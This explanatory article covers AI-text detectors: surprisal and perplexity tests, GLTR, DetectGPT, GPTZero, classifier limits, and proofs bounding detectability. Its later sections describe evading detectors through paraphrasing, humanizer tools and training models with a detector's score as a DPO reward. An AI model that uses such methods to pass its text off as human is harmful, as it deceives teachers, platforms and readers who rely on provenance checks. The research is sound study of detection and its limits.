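# How AI models get tuned to tests for machine-written text, and why those tests age quickly

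## How detectors work, and what happens when a measure becomes a target

AI text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. A detector gives the text a score and compares that score with a cut-off. Schools and universities use commercial products such as GPTZero and Pangram to screen assignments. The first tests aimed at modern language models appeared in 2019. Tests have since tended to work well on the models available when they were made, but less well on later models or on text that somebody has rewritten to pass. This is partly because new models write differently. Developers can also train a model to raise or lower almost any score that a computer can calculate.

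### Probabilities, sampling and surprisal

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do here.) In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives *all* a probability of .44, *the* .33, *your* .15 and *that* .08. To write, a program draws one of these words at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times for an essay. If it draws *all* first, the next probabilities include .77 for *the*, .17 for *your*, .04 for *our* and .02 for *of*.

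This drawing is called sampling, and its settings change the text. A program that always takes the most probable word produces generic and often repetitive prose, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Drawing from the full distribution makes sentences weird, because there are so many rare words that together they come up often enough to matter, even though each one is improbable. Developers usually choose something in between, most often with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from .44 to .59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to .27.

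Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability one quarter has 2. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal,

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

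so low perplexity means predictable text. Take two ways of finishing the sentence, and suppose that the model gives the last word a probability of one half in both.

| Ending | Probabilities | Surprisals in bits | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all the fish* | .44, .77, .50 | 1.18, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| *all of it* | .44, .02, .50 | 1.18, 5.64, 1.00 | 2.61 | 6.10 |

A perplexity of 1.81 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 1.81 equally likely words. One unexpected *of* more than triples the perplexity. The second ending is also more uneven, with a spike in the middle. This unevenness is called burstiness, and it measures how much sentence length or surprisal varies within a text.

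### What detectors measure

The oldest kind of detector for modern models is a statistical test on surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a language model. The test runs the text through a reference model, usually not the one suspected of writing it, and treats low or unusually even surprisal as a sign of machine origin. The reasoning is that sampling mostly picks words with a high probability under language models, while people make less predictable choices. GLTR (2019) and DetectGPT (2023) are early examples. Researchers call these tests zero-shot because they need no labelled texts.

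Other detectors measure features of writing style, such as function words (*the*, *of*, *upon*), punctuation and sentence length. The statistical study of these features, called stylometry, is much older than language models. Gwern.net's *'stylometry' directory* runs from Mosteller and Wallace's 1963 study of who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers* to Pangram's 2026 account of its AI detector. Some differences between human and machine text are as simple as word length. *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in six public datasets and found that words in the human texts averaged 5.1 characters. In the three datasets limited to one or two genres, the machine averages were 5.4 or more, reaching 6.1 in the most extreme case, and word length alone would have made a good detector. In the three large mixed-genre datasets the effect was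 negligible, so differences between genres, such as news reports and student essays, can hide much of what looks like a mark of machine writing.

In the third approach, a computer chooses the features. Developers collect texts labelled as human or machine and train a classifier to predict the label. GPTZero and Pangram both work this way, according to *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Classifiers tend to be very accurate on text that resembles their training examples, but the studies reviewed by Bevendorff and colleagues usually find that this accuracy does not carry over to other subject areas or to newer families of model. It is also hard to tell which features a classifier relies on, since training keeps whatever separates the human texts from the machine ones.

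Bevendorff and colleagues think there is a deeper problem with sorting text into human and machine categories. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate one human author, A, from a language model. It must still put a text by a second author, B, in one of the two categories, and B may be wrongly flagged as a machine. The developers can add B's work to the training set, but the same problem arises with a third author, C. Human writing has no single style, and nobody can collect a representative sample of all human writers. They argue that the method works for now because so much machine text lies far outside the range of ordinary human writing.

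### Thresholds and errors

A detector's score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a threshold. Suppose three human texts score .1, .3 and .6, and three machine texts score .5, .7 and .9. With a threshold of .4, the detector flags all the machine texts and one human text. Its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts labeled as machine-written, is one third. Its false negative rate, the share of machine-written texts labeled as human-written, is zero. At a threshold of .65, the two rates swap. No threshold makes both rates zero, because one human text scores higher than one machine text.

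Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual one is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human text. The six texts above make nine human–machine pairs, and the machine text scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about .89. Random guessing would give .5, and a perfect detector would score 1. AUROC depends on the texts as well as the detector, and it can change a lot when the texts change. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite a test in which Binoculars, a surprisal-based detector, reached an AUROC of at least .88 on several models' output but only .55 on Claude's.

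A detector with a good AUROC can still be unfit for judging individuals. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, using a detector with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 45 machine essays and about 10 human ones, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. At a false positive rate of 8%, it would flag 76 human essays, and most of the flagged essays would be human-written. Geng and Poibeau report a 2023 study in which a detector labelled up to 8% of genuine abstracts as machine-written.

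### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, mostly on huge numbers of web pages. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT in which the model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity. That was a reasonable continuation, since lists of exercises contain one such request after another.

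Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning). Then they show people, or another model, two answers to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and train the model to make answers like that one more probable. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, they also train on correctness. The last two steps commonly use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to raise a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning works the same way wherever that number comes from, so the reward can represent human preference, a correct sum, or one minus a detector's score.

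Post-training also narrows the way a model writes. Web text covers a wide range of registers, from legal notices to forum quarrels, while the examples and preferences used in post-training favour polished, structured and helpful answers. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and removed garbled ones from the base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The shift also appeared in a comparison that didn't use a detector: the post-trained text shared fewer and shorter word-for-word runs with a large collection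 of text from before 2023.

Xu and colleagues found much the same with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When the base model continued a human-written first sentence, GPTZero gave the result a 96.7% probability of being human and Pangram gave it 98.8%. The figures for the instruction-tuned version were 30.3% and 17.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning and to the surrounding text than to any constant property of machine writing.

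Base-model text can still be detected. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that *DivEye*, a detector built on variation in surprisal, reached 97.33% accuracy on base-model text when its training data included some. It reached 100% on some of the post-trained versions. The dataset was small and the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so the figure is weak evidence of how well *DivEye* would work in practice. Still, the result suggests that commercial detectors miss base-model text largely because their makers trained them to catch text from assistants, which are what nearly everyone uses.

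### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing over whether the public's demand for money followed incomes and interest rates predictably enough for policy to rely on it. Goodhart's estimates, published in 1970, suggested that it did. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank then used this work as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates could replace them if the relationship was stable. The new policy came in 1971, but in 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than Goodhart's equation predicted, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

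Critics blamed loose policy. Goodhart thinks much of the explanation is the change of rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits at market interest rates. Some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again, which increased the money supply but revealed little about the economy. The equation for a narrower definition of money, M1, continued to work. Such equations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and the one that failed worst was almost always for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. For a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart turned this observation into what *Whither Now?* calls a "jocular footnote": when a government tries to use a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

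The version most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) points out that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. This short form is catchier than Goodhart's but goes further than his evidence, in which some measures survived. It is safer to say that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. How much it loses depends on how hard people push and what else changes when they do. Later writers have sorted the failures into kinds.

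### Why a detector is exposed

Geng and Poibeau's central argument is that human and machine writing differ in how they are produced, but the texts themselves overlap. A detector can use only the words, so it relies on features that correlate with machine origin, such as low surprisal, long words or a polished assistant manner. These correlations exist because of how developers happened to train and run their models at the time. When developers change the training or settings, the correlates change too, even though a machine still wrote the text.

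Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study by Dubois and colleagues in which small changes to temperature and similar sampling settings severely reduced detectors' accuracy. Differences between human and machine text can also reverse in newer models. Bevendorff and colleagues found that most models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers, as earlier research had reported, but the newest ones they tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1) used a more varied one. A detector that treated a less varied vocabulary as a sign of AI would have rated those models' text as more human than text written by people.

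In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models had to tell AI-written group-chat messages from students' messages. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of AI. In these chats the signs pointed the wrong way, because the AI-written messages relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. They came from current models instructed to sound like a private group chat. The study suggests that the judging models had learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose, though its data could not test that explanation.

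Detectors also fare badly as targets because training can't change the fact they are meant to detect. If a developer trains a model against an arithmetic test, the model may get better at arithmetic, and then the higher score reflects a real improvement. But no training turns a machine-written text into a human-written one, so every machine text that moves below the detector's threshold is a new error, even though the text may have become better or more varied.

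How much effort goes into changing detectors or models depends on who benefits. Detector makers sell accuracy, so they have to keep finding new signs of machine-written text as the old ones become less reliable. AI labs want answers that customers like, so if readers tire of a recognisable AI style, a lab has a commercial reason to train it away. This may make detection less accurate even if the lab never looked at a detector. In experiments, researchers have deliberately trained models to escape detection, but there is no public evidence that a large lab has done so.

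Users of rewriting tools have the most direct interest in the score. Xu and colleagues note that companies now openly market "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors label it human. Some customers want to pass off work they did not do as their own. A researcher who writes in a second language and used a model to polish an original paper might want the same tool, for fear of an unfair accusation. Institutions that act on scores also worry about false accusations, which can damage a student's record and the university's own standing, while a missed case does the university little harm. Geng and Poibeau advise treating a detector's result as a reference and never as decisive, which is sound advice, though it makes detectors much less useful to institutions than they had hoped.

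## 2019 to 2023: the first statistical tests and two proofs about their limits

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smallest version first, because it was worried about misuse. People could hardly tell GPT-2's output from human writing without help, so researchers turned to statistics. The model's own probabilities were an obvious place to look, since GPT-2 had used them to choose every word.

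### GLTR

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes the Giant Language model Test Room, a web page where anyone can paste in a text and see its words coloured to help them judge whether a machine wrote it. At each position, a language model (the smallest GPT-2, or Google's BERT) ranks every word in its vocabulary from most to least probable. GLTR then colours the word that actually appears there green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. In a GPT-2 story about unicorns in the Andes, no word was purple and very few were red. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple words.

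To test whether the colours were informative, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 texts from each of three machine sources and three human ones. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of .87, against .71 for one that used average probability and .63 for one that counted words. They also asked 35 students to pick out the human-written texts, and the students were right 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them. Every student saw the colours in the second round, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the gain.

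GLTR works only if the program that wrote the text favoured words near the top of the list. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged this and considered what would happen if somebody forced the program to use improbable words. They expected the text to become less coherent and so less likely to fool human readers. This was a fair description of the trade-off in 2019, when programs needed to stick to probable words to write fluently.

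### The GPT-2 classifiers and the sampling problem

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers that OpenAI trained to detect text written by GPT-2. The first used only single words and pairs of words. It was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would give 50%. The second was adapted from RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, and was right about 95% of the time on the largest GPT-2. OpenAI published the code, although it acknowledged that people trying to avoid detection could use it too.

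The 95% depended on how the machine texts had been sampled. Two common methods at the time were top-k sampling, which draws only from the *k* most probable words, often 40, and nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 96%. The nucleus group is smaller when a few words hold most of the probability. When Solaiman and colleagues trained the RoBERTa classifier on top-40 text from the largest GPT-2, it scored about 99% on other top-40 text. It scored about 50% on text drawn from the full distribution, even when the same model had written it.

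Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, studied this more systematically. They used one GPT-2 model and varied only the sampling, with three settings. For each setting they trained a BERT classifier on up to 250,000 machine texts and as many excerpts from web pages, then tested it on text from all three. The excerpts were 192 tokens long, perhaps 140 words.

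| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on top-40 text | On nucleus text | On text from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-40 text | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus text | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Full-distribution text | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| An equal mixture | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

The first classifier had mostly learned to recognize how top-40 sampling narrows vocabulary. Under this setting, the 500 most common tokens held about 80% of the probability for the first word of a text. In human writing and under the other two settings, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. Without that clue, the classifier did little better than guessing on nucleus text and worse than guessing on text from the full distribution. Training on nucleus text or on a mixture helped a good deal, so detector makers could fix the weakness once they knew about it, though with some loss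 of accuracy on the easiest texts.

Human readers had the opposite difficulty. Students who had practised on ten examples found top-40 text the hardest to identify (64% accuracy, against 77% for nucleus text), because it contained few of the odd word choices that reveal machine writing. A developer who chose a sampling setting to please readers therefore also changed how well detectors worked, perhaps without thinking about detectors. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) shows that these settings also affect much newer detectors.

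Ippolito and colleagues also used GLTR's four colour groups as input to a classifier, which reached an AUROC of only .52 to .56. Their human texts came from the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 was trained on. Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts, so some of their .87 probably came from differences in genre. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that the colours would keep working as models improved. Researchers kept using GLTR's rank test as a baseline for later methods, and they were still using OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier for comparison in 2023.

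### GPTZero

By early 2023 students had ChatGPT, and teachers wanted a detector that they could use themselves. GPTZero, which Edward Tian launched that year, gave them two numbers. *Counter Turing Test (CT2)* (2023), a critical review of detection methods, describes the reasoning behind them. Human text should have a higher perplexity than machine text, and it should also be burstier. The review measures burstiness as

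$$b = \frac{\sigma/m - 1}{\sigma/m + 1}$$

where *m* is the average length of the stretches of text being compared and *σ* is their standard deviation. The result lies between −1 for perfectly regular text and 1 for extremely irregular text. Applied to sentences, the formula gives about −.90 for lengths of 14, 15 and 16 words and about −.16 for lengths of 5, 10 and 30, although both sets average 15.

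Both ideas are easy to explain, which helped GPTZero in schools, but neither was reliable. In the review's figures for three models, perplexity was lower in the machine text, as expected, but for two of them the gap was tiny. For one of those two, OPT, perplexity was 43 in the machine text and 47 in the human text, with standard deviations above 65. Burstiness should also have been lower in the machine text, but it was higher for all three models.

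People also write predictable prose. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure fell to 11.6%, so machine editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to perplexity, because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions. Schnell contrasts this result with a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test. Those detectors made almost no errors and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

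GPTZero became a commercial product and now uses a trained classifier in place of its original test, so early findings about perplexity and burstiness are weak evidence of how well the current version works.

### DetectGPT

GLTR and GPTZero both start from how probable a text is. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a text's probability with that of slightly reworded versions of itself. A model tends to pick a wording to which it gives a high probability, so most small changes should make the passage less probable. People choose their words for other reasons, and a small change to a human passage may move the probability either way. The test has five steps:

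1. Hide two-word stretches of the passage at random until 15% of its words are missing.
2. Have a second language model, T5, fill the gaps, which produces a slightly different passage. Repeat this about 100 times.
3. Calculate the log probability of the original and of every rewording under the model suspected of writing the passage.
4. Subtract the average for the rewordings from the figure for the original.
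5. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewordings' figures, and flag the passage if the answer is above a threshold.

Written as a formula, the fourth step is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where *x* is the passage and the $\tilde{x}_i$ are its *k* rewordings. Suppose a machine passage has a log probability of −200 and three rewordings have −206, −210 and −214. Their average is −210 and their standard deviation is 4, so *d* is 10 and the final score is 2.5. Now take a human passage that also has −200, with rewordings at −195, −199 and −206. These average −200, so the score is zero. A plain perplexity test could not separate two passages of the same length with these figures, but DetectGPT can.

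The method's full name refers to "probability curvature". On a map where height represents probability and similar passages lie close together, machine text tends to sit on hilltops, where nearby passages are less probable, while human text is more often on slopes. Mitchell and colleagues show that *d* approximates a standard mathematical measure of how sharply probability falls in all directions around a passage.

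DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of .97 on news articles by five models, while the best earlier test of this kind, based on word ranks, reached .87. It did worse on encyclopedia paragraphs, where its AUROC fell from .99 for GPT-2 to .79 for GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five. The RoBERTa classifiers failed completely on German news, which was very different from their training data. DetectGPT was almost unaffected by the change of language because it had no training data.

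The same experiments show that another early signal, entropy, was unstable. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. In 2008, Lavergne and colleagues associated high entropy with machine text. In GLTR's tests, machine text had low entropy, and Gehrmann and colleagues attributed the reversal to better models. Mitchell and colleagues found high entropy in machine text slightly more often than not, though the direction differed between news and fiction.

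DetectGPT needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to a passage, and ChatGPT did not provide them. Mitchell and colleagues could substitute another model's probabilities, but this made detection less accurate. Scoring 100 rewordings of every passage also takes a lot of computation, and *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) soon offered a version that needs less, based on the probabilities of individual words in their context.

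Rewriting by another model was a more serious problem. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) passed machine-written news articles through paraphrasing models. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from .965 to .252, which means it usually ranked the machine text as more human than the human text. A paraphrase comes from a different model, so there is little reason for it to sit at a local peak in the first model's probabilities. The larger RoBERTa classifier held up better, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of machine texts it caught fell from 100% to 60%. The rewriting reduced quality somewhat. Human raters gave high marks for preserving the content to 70% of one repeatedly applied paraphraser's output and 83% of another's.

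*Counter Turing Test* goes further and reports that curvature gave no useful signal for any of 15 models, even without paraphrasing. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mitchell and colleagues, who had tested some of the same model families. But *Counter Turing Test* used only 20 rewordings per text, and Mitchell and colleagues had found that accuracy kept rising up to about 100, so the newer test probably understates what DetectGPT could do on the models it was designed for.

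### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI launched a detector meant for text from many companies' models, whereas its 2019 classifier only had to recognise text from GPT-2. OpenAI said in its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), that reliably detecting all AI-written text was impossible. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, according to the company's statement in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. The technology news site DIGIT adds that the tool was very unreliable on texts of 1,000 characters or fewer, and that OpenAI told users not to base decisions mainly on it.

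The university in the previous section checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written. If the classifier performed there as it did on the challenge set, it would catch 13 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 86 human essays. Only about one flag in eight would be correct, which would make the tool of little use to a teacher. A challenge set may be harder than ordinary essays, however, and the 26% detection rate is not directly comparable with the 95% accuracy of 2019.

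On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy". Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* noted that the company announced this quietly, in an update to the original post. OpenAI said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from. Sacra's *OpenAI Pullback Enables GPTZero*, a piece of investor research, argues that the withdrawal left the market to specialist companies because the largest AI company no longer offered a free alternative.

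### The AI Detectability Index

In October 2023, *Counter Turing Test* proposed rating models rather than individual texts, which the tools described so far rate. A higher score on its AI Detectability Index means that a model's output is harder to detect. The researchers prompted 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with *New York Times* posts on Twitter. The newspaper articles linked in those posts supplied human text on the same subjects. Larger models generally scored higher. The researchers planned to publish the index as an open leaderboard and suggested that policymakers could use it.

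Suppose a government followed the suggestion and allowed only models below a certain score. A lab could comply by training its model to show more of the signs of machine writing that the index measures. The index's own methods would then detect the text easily, but a user could still paraphrase it, and a detector that relied on other signs might do no better than before. A company selling ghostwriting software would want a higher score and could train its model on the same calculation to raise it. Larger, more capable models also tended to score higher, so even a lab with no interest in hiding anything might come to treat a high rank as a mark of quality.

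A public index makes this kind of training easier than a private test would, because it gives developers a fixed measure and lets them check whether each new version's score has changed. No lab is known to have trained a model on the AI Detectability Index, but attaching consequences to the score, as proposed, would give labs a reason to start.

### A ceiling on every detector

If larger models are harder to detect, detection might eventually become impossible. In March 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this argument that applies to every detector, including ones that nobody has built. It depends on a quantity called total variation distance, or TV, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For each possible text, take the difference between the probability that a human writes it and the probability that the machine does, ignoring the sign.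 Add up all the differences and halve the total:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\left|P_{\text{human}}(x) - P_{\text{machine}}(x)\right|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. A simple example has only three possible texts.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from a human | .5 | .3 | .2 |
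| Probability from the machine | .4 | .3 | .3 |
| Difference | .1 | 0 | .1 |

The differences add up to .2, so TV is .1. The best a detector can do is flag text C. It then catches 30% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of .1, which equals TV. In general, whichever texts a detector flags, the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

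Sadasivan and colleagues turn this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under a curve plotting the share of machine texts caught against the false positive rate. The highest curve that the rule allows starts at a height of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate and levels off at 1. The area under it gives the bound:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

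With a TV of .1, this is .5 + .1 − .005 = .595, little better than guessing. With a TV of .5, it is .5 + .5 − .125 = .875, well above guessing. Even then, a school that can accept only 1% false positives would catch at most 51% of machine texts. At a TV of .1, it would catch at most 11%. To catch 90% with the same false positive rate, a detector needs a TV of at least .89, which means the two distributions can barely overlap.

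The bound is sound, but it implies that detection is getting harder only if better models have a smaller TV. Nobody can measure TV for real writing, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues offered two pieces of indirect evidence. In an artificial language where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text after sorting the vocabulary into five groups, and the estimated TV fell as the models grew. Sorting this coarse discards most of what a detector could use, and all four were base models.

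Mitchell and colleagues doubted the assumption that more capable models write more like humans, since DetectGPT still worked on the largest models they could test. They suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback might weaken this link. Later evidence supports the suggestion. Anand and colleagues found that commercial detectors flag text from post-trained models far more often than text from base models.

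Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a technical objection to the bound. Computers choose words using a pseudorandom generator rather than true randomness. The generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed, so for a given seed the machine can write only one text. Its distribution is therefore almost entirely separate from the human one, and TV is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical detector could use this difference without knowing the seed, and they proved that the bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for practical detectors that don't know it.

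### More texts from the same source

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but argued that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. An investigator can read hundreds of its posts, and small differences from human writing add up across them.

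Suppose TV is 0.1 because machines write a certain kind of post 40% of the time and people write it 30% of the time. A single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. But among 300 independent posts, a machine would write about 120 of that kind and a person about 90, with a typical random variation of about 8 either way. If the investigator flags accounts with more than 105 such posts, mistakes will be rare. With enough texts, detection is possible for any TV above zero, however small, but not for a TV of exactly zero.

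The theorem describes how the number of texts needed, *n*, grows:

$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

*δ* is the TV for one text, *ε* is the AUROC that the investigator wants, and Ω means *n* grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of texts. The proof also gives an explicit number of texts that is supposed to be enough, $\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}$. For an AUROC of .9, this comes to about 300 texts when TV is .1 and about 12 when TV is .5.

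These figures are a little too low to be guarantees, because the proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the ceiling set by Sadasivan and colleagues. Whether it does depends on the distributions. In the three-text world above, the ceiling is .595 and the best possible AUROC is .565. The main conclusion holds without that assumption, but the same method then needs about 460 texts at a TV of .1, or 19 at a TV of .5, to guarantee an AUROC of .9.

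A more practical difficulty is that the texts must be independent and all come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to related texts, such as sentences on one topic, and find that the more closely the texts are related, the more of them are needed. In their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from .73 with one passage to .97 with two. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a teacher cannot ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and that people may edit some of a bot's posts.

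Schnell explains that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues examine what happens as the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much evidence is needed to use any remaining difference. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) likewise describes the first result as leaving out the number and length of the texts. The second, more optimistic result suits a platform that monitors accounts, while the first result's bound applies to a teacher with one essay.

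### One short text

That teacher can't use either theorem to determine whether the essay is machine-written. TV describes whole distributions, so some individual texts can be easy to identify even when TV is low. Sadasivan and colleagues construct an extreme case to show that their bound can be reached. In their example with a TV of 0.1, 10% of the imaginary machine's texts are ones that no human would ever write. A detector could identify those texts with certainty, but the other 90% would be much harder to identify.

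The chance that a text is machine-written depends on how much more likely a machine is than a person to produce it, and on how common machine-written texts are. Suppose a machine is 20 times as likely as a person to produce a particular essay. If half of all submitted essays are machine-written, the chance that this one is machine-written is about 95%. If only 5% are, the chance is about 51%. A teacher usually knows neither the ratio nor the share of machine-written essays. Schnell points out that a score such as "98% AI-generated" may not be a probability, since it could be a rescaled model score or the fraction of sentences that look like AI.

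The theorems also compare one fixed distribution of human writing with one fixed machine distribution. As Schnell says, there are many of each in practice, since writers differ and a model's output changes with its version and instructions. A detector's best possible performance could be high for one pair of writer and model and low for another. The proofs assume that each text has a single source, so they do not cover an essay that a student drafted and a model polished.

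Longer texts are easier to classify, up to a point. The RoBERTa classifier passed 90% accuracy at about 70 English words, but it had been trained on text from GPT-2, the same model whose output it was used to detect. A longer text cannot make the best possible detector worse, because the detector could always ignore the extra words. Whether those words make detection much better depends on how they differ between people and machines, which has to be tested.

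Real detectors can also perform far below the theoretical limit. A perplexity test uses only one property of a text, so a developer can defeat it by changing that property, even if the machine's writing still differs greatly from human writing in other ways. The test's AUROC would then fall to .5 while TV stayed high, and a detector that used the remaining differences might work well. Sadasivan and colleagues expected attackers to try the harder task of training a model to imitate a particular group of people, which would reduce TV itself and so lower the limit for every detector.

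## 2023 to 2026: detector scores used as training rewards

Training a model to imitate real people would weaken every detector, but it is difficult. Someone who needs to pass only one detector can instead use its score as a training reward. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues tried this on ten detectors in 2023 (*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, 2024). Three of the researchers had helped build DetectGPT, one of the ten.

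### Preference training with a detector as the judge

Nicks and colleagues worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a base model. They gave it the first few words of a web page and had it write two continuations. The detector scored both, and the one with the more human score was marked as preferred. They collected thousands of these pairs, then trained the model to make the preferred continuations more probable and the others less probable. Post-training works the same way, except that a person or another model chooses which response is preferred.

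The aim of the training is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the opening, *y* is the continuation that the model writes, and *r* is the reward, which is high when the detector takes the text for human. The second term is a penalty for drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and *β* sets the price of moving.

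A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues this aim using only the pairs. For a preferred continuation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose *β* is 1. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the expression in brackets is 0, *σ* is .5 and the loss is .69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the other, *σ* rises to .8 and the loss falls to .22. With a *β* of .1, the same change lowers the loss only to .63, so training keeps pushing and the model drifts further. Only the order of the two detector scores matters, and a narrow difference counts as much as a wide one.

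For each detector, Nicks and colleagues trained several models and kept the most evasive one that still predicted human web text nearly as well as the original model. The tests based on probabilities or ranks used Llama 2 itself as the reference model. This favoured the detectors, since a real user would rarely know which model to choose.

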